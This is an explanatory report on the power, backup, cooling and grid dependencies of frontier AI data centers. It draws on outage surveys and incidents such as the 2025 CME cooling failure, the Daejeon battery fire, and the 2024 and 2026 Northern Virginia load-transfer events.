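# Physical and Grid Vulnerabilities of Frontier AI Data Centers

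## What does a large training cluster need to keep running?

A frontier AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run their most capable AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, step by step until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model. A training cluster is a group of many thousands of chips, usually on one site, that work together to train one model.

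A large training cluster needs as much electricity as a city, a way to move the resulting heat outdoors, and control over physical access to the machines. Each of these depends on equipment that can break or be attacked. Grid regulators and security researchers have started to study these dependencies closely because the largest sites now matter to both grid stability and national security.

### From the power line to the chip

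Electricity travels long distances at high voltage because delivering the same power then takes less current, which wastes less energy in the wires. Processors run at about one volt, so much of a data center's electrical equipment is there to lower the voltage.

The first large step down in voltage happens in a substation, where transformers and switches connect high-voltage lines to local users. A transformer changes the voltage by passing power between coils of wire around a shared iron core. Large transformers take a long time to replace. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that average lead times roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

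On-site power layouts vary. *EasyRider* (2026) describes one in which power arrives at 13.8 kilovolts and an on-site substation feeds switchgear, the heavy switches and breakers that route current and cut off a failed circuit. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and distribution units that each serve a floor or a row, to the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) gives an example design that starts at 35 kilovolts, which a transformer reduces to 415 or 480 volts before the UPS. Converters then turn alternating current into direct current at 400 volts and lower it to about 48 volts, then to about one volt next to the chip.

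Delivering power to the racks is getting harder as each rack draws more of it. Older racks peaked at around 30 kilowatts. AI racks now draw more than 100, and engineers are preparing for a full megawatt. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a one-megawatt rack at 48 volts needs about 20,000 amperes. Many engineers want to distribute direct current at 800 volts instead, which would reduce that to 1,250 amperes. The change would also remove conversion stages, leaving fewer parts that can fail. However, Song and colleagues point out that direct-current systems are worse at interrupting a short circuit, so their protection needs more rigorous design.

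The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) protects computers from upstream power problems, such as grid faults. A fault is a short circuit or a broken conductor on the grid. It lowers the voltage nearby until protective switches isolate the damaged section, normally within a fraction of a second. Computers are sensitive even to dips this short. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the common types of UPS in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, its review of a 2024 disturbance. Some sites use central battery units of two to five megawatts, and others put a small battery unit in each rack. A third design uses a flywheel, whose momentum supplies power while a diesel engine starts. How these units behave largely determines a site's ride-through, its ability to stay connected to the grid during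 a brief voltage dip.

### What backup power covers

In a full outage, batteries and flywheels carry the load only until generators take over. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) puts that at a few seconds after the interruption.

Most of those generators burn diesel, which keeps well in a tank. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports that they can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored on site. Nathalie Limandibhratha, a power analyst at BloombergNEF, said in Inside Climate News' *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace* that the industry has no consensus on the right number of hours, and that some companies facing new rules in Texas are considering 50 to 100. Once the stored fuel runs out, a site depends on deliveries, possibly during a regional emergency.

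The generators produce two to four megawatts each, so one gigawatt takes 250 to 500 of them. Actual plans call for similar numbers. Amazon plans 238 at one of the sites it is building for the AI laboratory Anthropic, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Rives and Bennett (2026) reported on applications for 649 at a 21-building Amazon campus in North Carolina.

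Some operators do not give all their equipment backup power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a training site where the AI chips have neither a UPS nor on-site generators, because the company chose a location with a very reliable grid supply. Microsoft expects 99.99 percent availability there (about 53 minutes of downtime a year) for the price of 99.9 percent (almost nine hours). This may well be sensible for training, which can restart from a saved copy, but it would be less suitable for a hospital's records.

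Other companies generate their own electricity from the start, often because a grid connection takes years. Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant. Most on-site plants burn natural gas, which makes a site less dependent on transmission lines but more dependent on a pipeline. Inside Climate News points out that operators cannot store natural gas on site the way they store diesel.

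### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A server rack not used for AI commonly draws about 10 kilowatts, which fans and air conditioning can handle. Microsoft's newest racks draw about 140 kilowatts, which is too much for air cooling.

Liquid cooling carries heat away from the chips. Pumps push coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips, and the warmed coolant transfers its heat to a separate water loop, typically in a cabinet called a coolant distribution unit. The water flows to chillers, which work like very large refrigerators and move the heat outdoors. Air-cooled chillers blow outside air over their coils, while water-cooled chillers transfer the heat to another loop of water, part of which evaporates in a cooling tower.

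The choice of cooling system affects what else the site depends on. Evaporative towers need a steady water supply, which can stop for political as well as technical reasons. Song and colleagues mention a utility authority near Detroit that suspended water to one data center for 12 months in 2026. Microsoft's closed loop avoids most of this dependence. The company fills it once, with about as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and expects the fill to last more than six years.

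Pumps and chillers need power too. Cooling can take 10 to 20 percent of a site's electricity, and in the layout that *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* describes, the same 480-volt supply feeds both the cooling and the computers. NERC found that cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage dips. A power failure is also a cooling failure unless the backup covers both. If batteries kept the chips running without the pumps, the chips would heat up. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several systems that looked independent.

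Cooling equipment also has to be outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI notes that operators cannot count on keeping a large site's location secret.

### How large the sites are

Companies rarely publish exact figures for power capacity, so the best numbers are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. For November 2026, it estimates about 1,037 megawatts for the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, 946 for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, and 824 for the site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

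These figures count only the computing hardware. Epoch AI multiplies them by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon to include cooling and electrical losses at peak, which would put New Carlisle near 1,240 megawatts. About 80 percent of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's actual computing capacity could easily be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The largest planned site in the data should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

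Chip counts are harder to compare, because a new chip does the work of several old ones. Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By that measure, the largest site had about 80,000 chips in August 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026, and the record has doubled roughly every seven months. Morales put SpaceXAI's expected total at 1.44 million physical chips. A site's chips may not all serve one training run, because many sites divide them among several jobs or customers.

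### Why a training run cannot simply move

Ordinary cloud computing consists of many separate jobs, such as serving web pages, running databases and streaming video. These jobs start and finish at different times, so total demand stays fairly level. When one server fails, another can usually take over its work.

In training, thousands of chips perform the same computation at once on different pieces of data. They then exchange results and update the weights before the next step begins. Each chip must wait for the others, so a failed chip or a broken network link can delay all of them.

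To limit the work lost when a run is interrupted, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run from which it can restart. After a sudden outage, the operator loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to start again. Interruptions are less serious for training than for a live service because no customer is waiting for an answer. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that operators would pay less than a tenth as much for electricity to keep interruptible jobs going, such as the main phase of training, as they would for on-demand services under contract.

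A training run is harder to move than to pause. It can resume elsewhere only if a second site has a comparable number of free chips, connected in a similar way, and already holds the checkpoint and the training data. Few sites meet these conditions. Researchers have shown that AI work can shift between regions to relieve the grid, but the demonstration that Song and colleagues describe used a 130-kilowatt cluster, which is less power than a single Microsoft rack uses.

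Companies may start spreading single training runs over several sites. In late 2025 Epoch AI guessed that training on one site would remain normal for another two years, though it said this was far from clear. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft says that training a frontier model already takes several data centers, which it links with its own fiber network. The two views are closer than they sound, because Microsoft counts fine-tuning, evaluation and the production of synthetic data as part of training, and much of that work does not need every chip to work in sync. Spreading a run would not automatically make it safer, since each link between sites can also fail.

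### Who controls which part

The laboratory that trains a model often owns none of the equipment. According to Epoch AI, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it, while Oracle owns the Abilene site and OpenAI uses it. Anthropic also uses computers that belong to SpaceXAI, a competitor. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta owns the sites it uses.

A lab that rents its computers controls the training software, the checkpoint schedule and who may read the weights. The cloud company usually manages the UPS, generators, cooling and guards. Sometimes the site is also leased from a landlord. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one such lease. The local utility maintains the lines outside the fence. The grid operator balances supply and demand across a region and typically owns none of the lines.

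In practice, the roles of data centers and utilities overlap. At the North Carolina campus, both Amazon and the utility Duke Energy applied to run diesel generators. In the 2024 disturbance that NERC reviewed, data centers' own controls moved about 1,500 megawatts of demand to backup power after a grid fault. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of this load. The switch protected the computers but surprised grid operators and left the grid with a sudden surplus of power.

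NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) offers voluntary advice to a dozen kinds of organization, from transmission owners to manufacturers of data center equipment. It acknowledges that large electricity users were historically required to do little to keep the grid reliable. Responsibility for security is also divided. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists weaknesses for which several vendors share responsibility among the most urgent to fix. It adds that private firms are likely to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach. A laboratory that is willing to spend more still has no authority over the utility's substation.

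### Interruption, theft and tampering

Harm to a cluster can take three forms. Interruption or destruction stops the work, whether a storm cuts the power or an attacker wrecks the machines. Theft of the weights gives someone else a copy of the model but leaves the cluster running. Tampering changes the hardware, the software or the model itself, so that it leaks information or later misbehaves. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) similarly distinguishes theft, sabotage, and covert access for surveillance or manipulation, though its "sabotage" includes damage to digital systems.

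The distinction matters because a defense against one threat rarely works against another. A second grid connection or more generators will shorten an outage but won't stop an employee from copying files. Limits on outgoing data are promising against theft because frontier weights run to terabytes, which IAPS considers hard to move out unnoticed, but they don't protect against a transformer fire. A fence keeps intruders away from both the transformer and the chips, but it doesn't stop an attacker from altering a cable, cooling part or power unit before the owner receives and installs it.

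Recovery also depends on the type of incident. After an outage, the operator repairs the equipment and restarts from the last checkpoint. A theft leaves the original in place, so there is nothing to restore. After tampering, restarting from the last checkpoint may not remove the alteration, because the checkpoint may contain it too.

Keeping checkpoints at a distant second site helps protect against fire or attack, but it can increase the risk of theft because every checkpoint contains the model's weights at the time it was saved. Since a thief can target whichever site is less protected, the second site needs the same guards, access rules and limits on outgoing data as the first.

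## How often do power and cooling fail by accident, and what does it cost a training run?

Nearly half of data center operators have had an outage in the past three years, though most of those outages were minor. The usual cause of serious outages is a failure of the site's own power equipment. A training run that loses power or cooling normally loses hours of work, because the operator can restart from a checkpoint once the site recovers, but a fire can delay the run by months.

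### What operators report

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and advises their owners, has run an annual industry survey for 16 years. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covers 801 owners and operators surveyed in April and May 2026. Of the 715 who answered the question about outages, 47 percent had experienced an outage in the past three years, down from 74 percent in 2020. Nearly three-quarters of those who had an outage rated their worst one negligible or minimal. One in ten rated it serious or severe, which on Uptime's scale means financial losses, compliance breaches or a damaged reputation.

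Of the 85 people who answered a question about the cause of their most recent outage, 56 percent named power. No more than 13 percent named any other single cause, including cooling. Even if these respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, so the rise from 45 percent in 2025 may be chance. Donnellan and colleagues also suspect that the 2025 figure was unusually low.

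By "power," Uptime means equipment on the site. It expects a data center's own backup to cover a grid failure, so if the grid goes down and a generator fails to start, Uptime counts the generator as the cause. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) includes a second Uptime survey, run in February and March, which suggests that many outages start in the backup equipment itself. Among 129 respondents with major power-related outages, who could each pick up to three common causes, 39 percent named UPS failures, 34 percent named the switches that move a site from grid to backup power, and 28 percent named generators.

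Cooling causes fewer outages than power. The second survey also asked about interruptions to computer services, including those that began outside the data center. Of 403 respondents, 23 percent named the network as the most common cause, 21 percent named power and 8 percent named cooling.

Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a primary cause. In the second survey, 92 percent of 220 respondents said that it had contributed to their significant outages, but that includes 30 percent who called the contribution minor. Another 31 percent called it major. The most common mistake was failing to follow an established procedure, named by 59 percent of respondents to a related question. In the annual survey, 89 percent of those who had suffered a damaging outage thought that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Hindsight probably inflates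 that number, but it suggests that many outages would still happen even with more backup equipment.

### What the surveys miss

This evidence depends on what people choose to report. The surveys are anonymous, and the answers can vary with the respondent's job, since a facilities manager and a software manager may know about different incidents. Uptime rates the accuracy of its surveys as fair to good and that of public reports as poor. It collected 122 publicly reported outages in 2025, but these overrepresent large services whose customers notice outages, and may omit even a major fire in a building that has not opened yet. Uptime's most accurate records come from members who share details under a nondisclosure agreement, so outsiders cannot check them.

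Other counts give different impressions. EconoTimes' *Fluke Survey Finds 78% of Data Center Operators Faced Power Issues* describes a survey commissioned in 2026 by Fluke, a maker of electrical test tools. The 78 percent figure covers one year, while Uptime's covers three, but Fluke's includes serious near-misses and delays. The Energy Incident Register, an independent public list, shows data center fires and power failures rising from eight in 2024 to 20 in 2025, with 19 more by mid-October 2026, according to the Russian news site ServerNews (2026). More buildings and closer press attention could explain much of that increase, which is compatible with Uptime's finding that the average operator has fewer outages than before.

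More seriously, the surveys mostly describe ordinary data centers. Only 24 percent of operators in the 2026 survey had any rack drawing 30 kilowatts or more. In Uptime Institute's *Global Annual Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), 11 percent of 339 respondents said an outage had affected their ability to train or run AI models. That is fewer than 40 organizations, and many of them probably run much smaller systems than a frontier laboratory does.

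Donnellan and colleagues say in the outage analysis that most very large AI sites have opened too recently for anyone to understand how often they fail, or why. They are concerned because some companies built large training sites quickly, with designs that resemble cryptocurrency mines and relatively little backup, though newer sites seem to have more. Shortages of generators, transformers and UPS units have also led some owners to buy used equipment or turn to suppliers with no track record in data centers. Uptime believes this has already contributed to several failures. Until better figures exist, individual accidents are the best guide to what can go wrong.

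### A cooling failure in Illinois

CME Group runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, and its main computers are in a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois. On November 26, 2025, staff and contractors there did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, CyrusOne said in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system became overloaded.

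The failure developed slowly. CyrusOne first told clients about a problem at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME did not announce a trading halt until 8:41 that evening. The site's staff had at least half a day to fix the cooling, but their first attempts made it worse, and several chillers failed. The temperature inside passed 38°C (100°F), even though the weather outside was frigid and the site never lost power.

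CyrusOne recovered by restarting some chillers at limited capacity and bringing in temporary cooling equipment. Trading stopped for about 10 hours. CME had a backup site near New York but did not use it because it expected a short outage (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*). The Aurora building was about 20 years old and lacked automation for some critical functions, according to Carrier Management (2025). CyrusOne has since changed its cold-weather procedures, added engineers on site and increased training.

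If someone had acted on the early warning, a training cluster would have lost almost no completed work in the same failure, because hours of notice are enough to save a checkpoint and shut the machines down in order. But staff at an AI site could misjudge the failure as easily as CME did. They would rely on the building operator's estimate of the repair time to decide whether to pause or move a run, and early estimates are often wrong.

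### A battery fire in South Korea

The fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which hosts much of the South Korean government's computing, did far more lasting damage. It began on the evening of September 26, 2025, while contractors were removing aging lithium-ion UPS batteries from the server floor. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) reports that the removal was a precaution and that the first battery to burn was in the basement, where the contractors were taking the old units. The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* reports that the fire started in a computer room on the fifth floor.

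The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)* reported that the fire destroyed all 384 UPS batteries. The fire directly damaged 96 government computer systems. Officials shut down another 551 to protect them, so about 85 percent of the 647 systems initially counted went offline without direct fire damage. The government later raised the number of affected systems to 709.

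Half of the systems were running again 21 days after the fire. The last ones returned on December 30, after 95 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 4.3 percent of the systems had a standby server that could take over at once. More had copies of their data elsewhere, but they still needed working computers to run on.

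The worst loss was the G-Drive, a shared drive where civil servants kept their files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. The agency's director said the fire caused no other significant data loss apart from that day's backups. An AI company that kept every checkpoint in the building where it trains would lose the whole run in such a fire, possibly months of work by tens of thousands of chips.

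Fires like this are still rare, but Donnellan and colleagues find that major data center fires have gradually become more frequent, partly because of lithium-ion UPS batteries. They add that the increase may partly reflect the number of new buildings and may not mean the batteries are especially dangerous. Very sensitive smoke detectors combined with sprinklers are now the preferred defense against battery fires, but they may cause more precautionary shutdowns.

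### Why dense racks heat up faster

On August 19, 2026, a storm hit a data center used by Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. It disabled the building management system and stopped the chilled-water loop. The halls overheated within about two hours, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis us-central1 service disruption on August 19* (2026). Servers, network switches and rack power systems then began shutting down automatically to avoid damage, which disrupted services across Nebius' central US region.

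Two hours is a fairly generous warning. How quickly equipment overheats depends on how much heat it produces and how much material is nearby to absorb it:

time = mass × specific heat × temperature rise ÷ power

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a material by one degree Celsius. For water it is about 4.2 kilojoules, higher than that of most materials.

The typical rack in Uptime's 2026 survey draws about 11 kilowatts, while Microsoft's newest AI racks draw about 140. Suppose that cooling stops and each rack can pass its heat only to 100 kilograms of water, a round number for illustration. Warming that water by 10°C takes 4,200 kilojoules, which the 11-kilowatt rack would produce in a little over six minutes and the 140-kilowatt rack in 30 seconds.

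Real buildings have more time than this because they hold far more water in pipes and sometimes in tanks, and because walls, floors and metal racks absorb some heat. But the water helps only while pumps keep it moving past the chips. Heat in an air-cooled hall can spread through a large room, whereas nearly all the heat in a liquid-cooled rack has to leave through the coolant. If the coolant stops flowing, heat builds up around the chips too quickly for someone to walk over and restart a pump.

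AI chips have automatic protection against overheating. *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026) reports that even a brief loss of cooling can force them to slow down or shut off. A cooling failure is therefore much more likely to interrupt a training run than to destroy the hardware. From the outside, it can still look like a power failure. In May 2026, rising temperatures in one Amazon Web Services data center in Northern Virginia led to a loss of power to the affected servers, according to *AWS hit by US-East-1 outage after data center thermal event* (Network World, 2026).

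### When the backup fails too

Data centers have spare chillers and pumps, but these don't help if the same problem disables them too. Every chiller in a building faces the same outdoor temperature, so a very hot day may disable them all. In July 2022, during a heat wave in London, several redundant cooling systems at a Google data center failed at the same time. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* describes how engineers tried to repair them during the day and then turned off part of the site at 6 p.m. to protect the machines.

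A shared power supply can have the same effect. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research center in New York State, described an incident in which a single UPS failed and all the chillers and water pumps shut down. The data center overheated, and staff began turning off computers to reduce the heat. Engineers traced the UPS failure to a broken inverter, the part that turns the batteries' direct current into alternating current. The site had three sets of chillers and pumps, and the engineers could not immediately explain why all of them had stopped. They restored service by connecting the affected equipment directly to the utility, which left the computers exposed to any disturbance on the grid.

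The building management system is another shared dependency. Its sensors, controllers and software measure temperatures and pressures and adjust the chillers, pumps, valves and fans in response. Central control saves energy and lets a small staff run a large site, but one bad sensor reading, faulty update or failed controller can cause wrong instructions to go to several machines at once. A shared controller can stop two chillers even if they are in separate rooms and have separate power supplies.

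Accidents and attacks can cause many of the same problems. Donnellan and colleagues report that the growing integration of building controls with ordinary computer systems has widened security risks to include misconfigured settings, access control failures, and disruptions that staff cause while installing patches or responding to an incident. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023) covers computers that control physical equipment, including building automation, and advises owners to separate these systems from their office networks. Separation limits how far an intruder or a faulty change can spread, but it would not help with a fault inside the building management system itself. To handle such a fault, each chiller and pump needs to be able to run safely on local controls when the central system stops responding.

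### How often training stops anyway

Training runs stop often even when power and cooling work. The best public log, though now old, is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops for maintenance and updates, and the other 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. About 78 percent of the unexpected stops came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most often in the AI chips or their memory.

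Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. If that figure holds for the 54 days, each stop took up less than 17 minutes on average. Automation made this possible, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 chips that spent 97 percent of its time on useful work. Both clusters are far smaller than the largest ones of 2026, and companies have published little about how often those stop.

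More chips mean more failures. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 caused interruptions as often as Meta's did, the training run would stop about every half hour. If each restart took an hour, the run would never make progress. Companies that train at this scale must have more reliable hardware, much faster restarts, or software that can continue when a few machines fail.

This experience makes training runs unusually tolerant of short power and cooling failures, because the software is already built to handle interruptions. But the fast methods for replacing one broken server don't work when every server goes down. After a site-wide outage, staff have to restore power and cooling, restart the network and storage, and find the machines that no longer work before they can load the checkpoint.

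### What an outage costs

A simple formula gives the average work lost to a brief outage:

loss = chips × (half the checkpoint interval + restart time)

The formula uses half the interval because, on average, an outage happens halfway between two checkpoints. With 100,000 chips, a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a one-hour restart, the loss is 100,000 × (0.25 + 1), or 125,000 chip-hours, which comes to $250,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

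Most of this loss comes from the restart. Saving a checkpoint every 10 minutes would reduce the total by about 17,000 chip-hours, while cutting the restart time to 30 minutes would reduce it by 50,000. Saving checkpoints more often also takes more storage and network capacity and can slow training.

For longer outages, the total loss must also include idle time, which soon outweighs everything else. The table applies the durations of the Illinois and South Korean incidents to the same hypothetical cluster.

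| Time without service before the restart | Chip-hours lost |
|---|---|
| A few seconds | 125,000 |
| 10 hours, as at CME | 1,125,000 |
| 95 days, as for the last systems in Daejeon | about 228 million |

The 10-hour outage would cost about $2.25 million at the same price. That is expensive by ordinary standards, since only 19 percent of the 77 operators who gave Uptime a figure put the cost of their outage above $1 million. But it is modest for a large AI company. A 90-day run on 100,000 chips uses 216 million chip-hours, so the outage would waste about half a percent of the run.

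After a serious fire, the owner has to buy new chips, UPS units and switchgear, even if a checkpoint has saved the run's progress. Donnellan and colleagues warn of significant delays for much of the electrical equipment.

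## Why do data centers drop off the grid together when voltage dips?

When a power line fails, the voltage drops over a wide area for a fraction of a second. Many data centers in that area protect their servers by switching to backup power, which engineers call a load transfer. The servers keep running, but the grid suddenly has more generation than demand, so its frequency and voltage rise.

The largest known cases happened in Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts moved to backup power during a disturbance that NERC reviewed. A similar accident in July 2026 led to about 3,870 megawatts of load transfers.

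### How a short dip creates a surplus

Computing equipment needs the same power whether the voltage is high or low, so if the voltage falls by a fifth, the equipment must draw 25 percent more current. Every UPS has a limit on how much current it can take in. The manufacturer Schneider Electric said in slides for NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) that its traditional UPS models switch to battery when a dip pushes them to that limit.

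Servers without a UPS tend to shut off during short, deep voltage dips because their own power electronics store little energy (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025, *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*). A training site whose chips have no UPS, like the one Microsoft described, would probably lose part of a run in the same fault that switches neighboring sites to their batteries. Demand on the grid falls in both cases.

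Generators on US grids turn in step to produce alternating current at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles per second. When demand suddenly drops, their turbines briefly receive as much steam, gas or water as before. The extra energy makes the generators spin faster, which raises the frequency until control systems reduce their output.

Voltage also rises when data centers disconnect, because power lines lose less voltage when they carry less current. Utilities use capacitor banks to offset the losses under heavy current, and the banks keep raising the voltage after the current falls, so operators have to switch some of them off. PJM, which operates the grid in a region of the eastern United States that includes Northern Virginia, monitors both frequency and voltage because spikes can damage equipment or cause further disturbances.

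### Why so many sites respond at once

Utilities have always expected to lose some demand after a fault. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao et al., 2026) explains that the loss used to be small because homes, shops and factories are spread out and use many kinds of equipment. Grid planners concentrated on the opposite problem, the sudden loss of a power plant.

Data centers often stand close together, so a single fault lowers the voltage at many of them at once. Their equipment is also similar. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, wrote in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry reused designs across campuses, which made the sites likely to disconnect together.

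Equipment and settings seem to matter more than distance from the fault. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, has installed detailed meters at 51 data centers. It told the NERC conference that some sites stayed on the grid through a fault no matter how close they were to it. Buildings owned by the same company sometimes reacted differently to similar dips. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found the same variation among large electronic loads there (ERCOT, 2025, slides).

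### Why some sites stay away for hours

A brief drop off the grid can be harmless. Shamseldein and colleagues say that a temporary fall in demand may even help the grid while the voltage is very low. They are more concerned that a site may then stay off the grid, return too slowly, or return in an uncontrolled surge of demand.

How long a data center stays off the grid depends heavily on its type of UPS. A battery system normally moves the load back to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A flywheel system doesn't return quickly once its diesel engine is running, and NERC found that staff typically have to move the load back manually. A fault that lasts less than a tenth of a second can therefore leave a site with a flywheel system running on diesel for hours.

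Some sites also have controls that count voltage disturbances. If enough disturbances occur close together, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it manually. Data centers with either central or rack-level batteries can use these controls, so a battery UPS doesn't guarantee a quick return to the grid.

Counting disturbances may make sense for one building, since repeated dips can signal a longer outage, but it conflicts with the way utilities restore power lines. Many faults are temporary, such as when a branch touches a wire and falls away. Automatic switches therefore disconnect the line after a fault, reconnect it, and disconnect it again if the fault remains. If the fault is permanent, each reconnection causes another dip, and a data center's controls may count them all.

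Cooling problems can also keep a site off the grid. Shamseldein and colleagues warn that even when a UPS carries the servers through a dip, chillers or other supporting equipment may fail, sometimes several seconds later. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told NERC after the 2024 event that cooling is critical following a voltage disturbance. The risk is greatest for dense AI racks, which overheat fastest.

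### The July 2024 event

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic switches disconnected the line, tried several times to reconnect it, and then left it off. The switches worked as designed, and each resulting voltage dip lasted less than a tenth of a second.

All of the lost demand came from data centers. Bauer reports that it was spread over about 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations, and that each accounted for between 2 and 85 megawatts. One of today's largest AI campuses could cause a drop of similar size by itself.

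Most of the lost load, about 1,260 megawatts, disconnected during one of the attempts to restore the line and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the way those attempts interacted with the data centers' controls, which count voltage dips. Neither the utility nor the data center owners had coordinated the two systems.

The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7 percent above nominal, and Dominion disconnected nine capacitor banks within seven minutes to bring it down. NERC concluded that neither increase endangered the grid. It also found no serious problems when the load came back, but warned that future reconnections could cause trouble if many sites returned at once.

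### What changed in 2025

On February 17, 2025, a tree struck a line in Dominion's territory, and data centers again moved to backup power. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 megawatts, while Dominion put it at 1,800 megawatts in the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025). As in 2024, the load took more than three hours to return.

Dominion then worked with data center owners to adjust their settings. On June 19, another fault occurred on the same line. About 1,300 megawatts of load at 20 facilities switched to backup power, but this time all of it returned to the grid within 20 to 90 seconds. Dominion credits the new settings. The two dips may have differed in depth or length, but those differences alone probably don't explain why the return time fell from hours to seconds.

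The adjustments seem to have done much less to keep data centers connected, since most of the load still disconnected. At the NERC conference in February 2026, Dominion said it had seen several transfers of 500 to 1,700 megawatts since July 2024. In the transfers after the first two, most of the load came back within about 1 to 15 minutes.

### The July 2026 event

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a wire on another high-voltage line in Northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. A badly tightened connection had apparently made the sleeve overheat, according to Dominion's preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Dominion inspected the remaining bolts on the line and found no other problems. It scheduled a formal root-cause analysis for September 2026, so the explanation could still change.

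The line's protection again worked correctly, but 2,970 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power. Grid voltage then rose, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The two waves total 4,069 megawatts, but Dominion's total demand fell by 3,869, possibly because some load returned between the waves or other customers' demand changed.

The second wave is especially worrying because it was set off by data centers disconnecting to protect their equipment. In 2024, NERC traced most of the lost load to voltage dips caused by the damaged line itself. In 2026, about a quarter of the load disconnected because voltage rose after the first data centers dropped off.

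Demand in Dominion's area fell by more than a fifth. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the frequency rose to 60.092 hertz and that sensors recorded voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes the standard allows. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically or on operators' orders, and the data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

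PJM says there were no significant effects on reliability, but *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) notes that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal. The cause was an ordinary accident, as in 2024, and operators recovered both times. The load returned much sooner in 2026 than in 2024, but more than two and a half times as much had disconnected.

### The record in Ireland and Texas

Other grids have had similar problems. The Irish figures in the table come from SONI (2026), the grid operator in Northern Ireland. The Texas figures come from an article by Brandon Owens, founder of the energy data platform AIxEnergy.

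| Date | Place | Demand lost (megawatts) | What left the grid, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2020 to Mar. 2023 | Texas | about 400 to 700 in each of eight events | Load at one industrial site |
| Jan. 7, 2022 | Ireland | 74 | 16% of data center demand |
| Dec. 7, 2022 | Texas | about 1,560 | Many kinds of load, including about 162 megawatts at ten large electronic sites |
| Dec. 13, 2022 | Ireland | 204 | 34% of data center demand |
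| July 10, 2024 | Virginia | about 1,500 | Data centers, mostly for hours |
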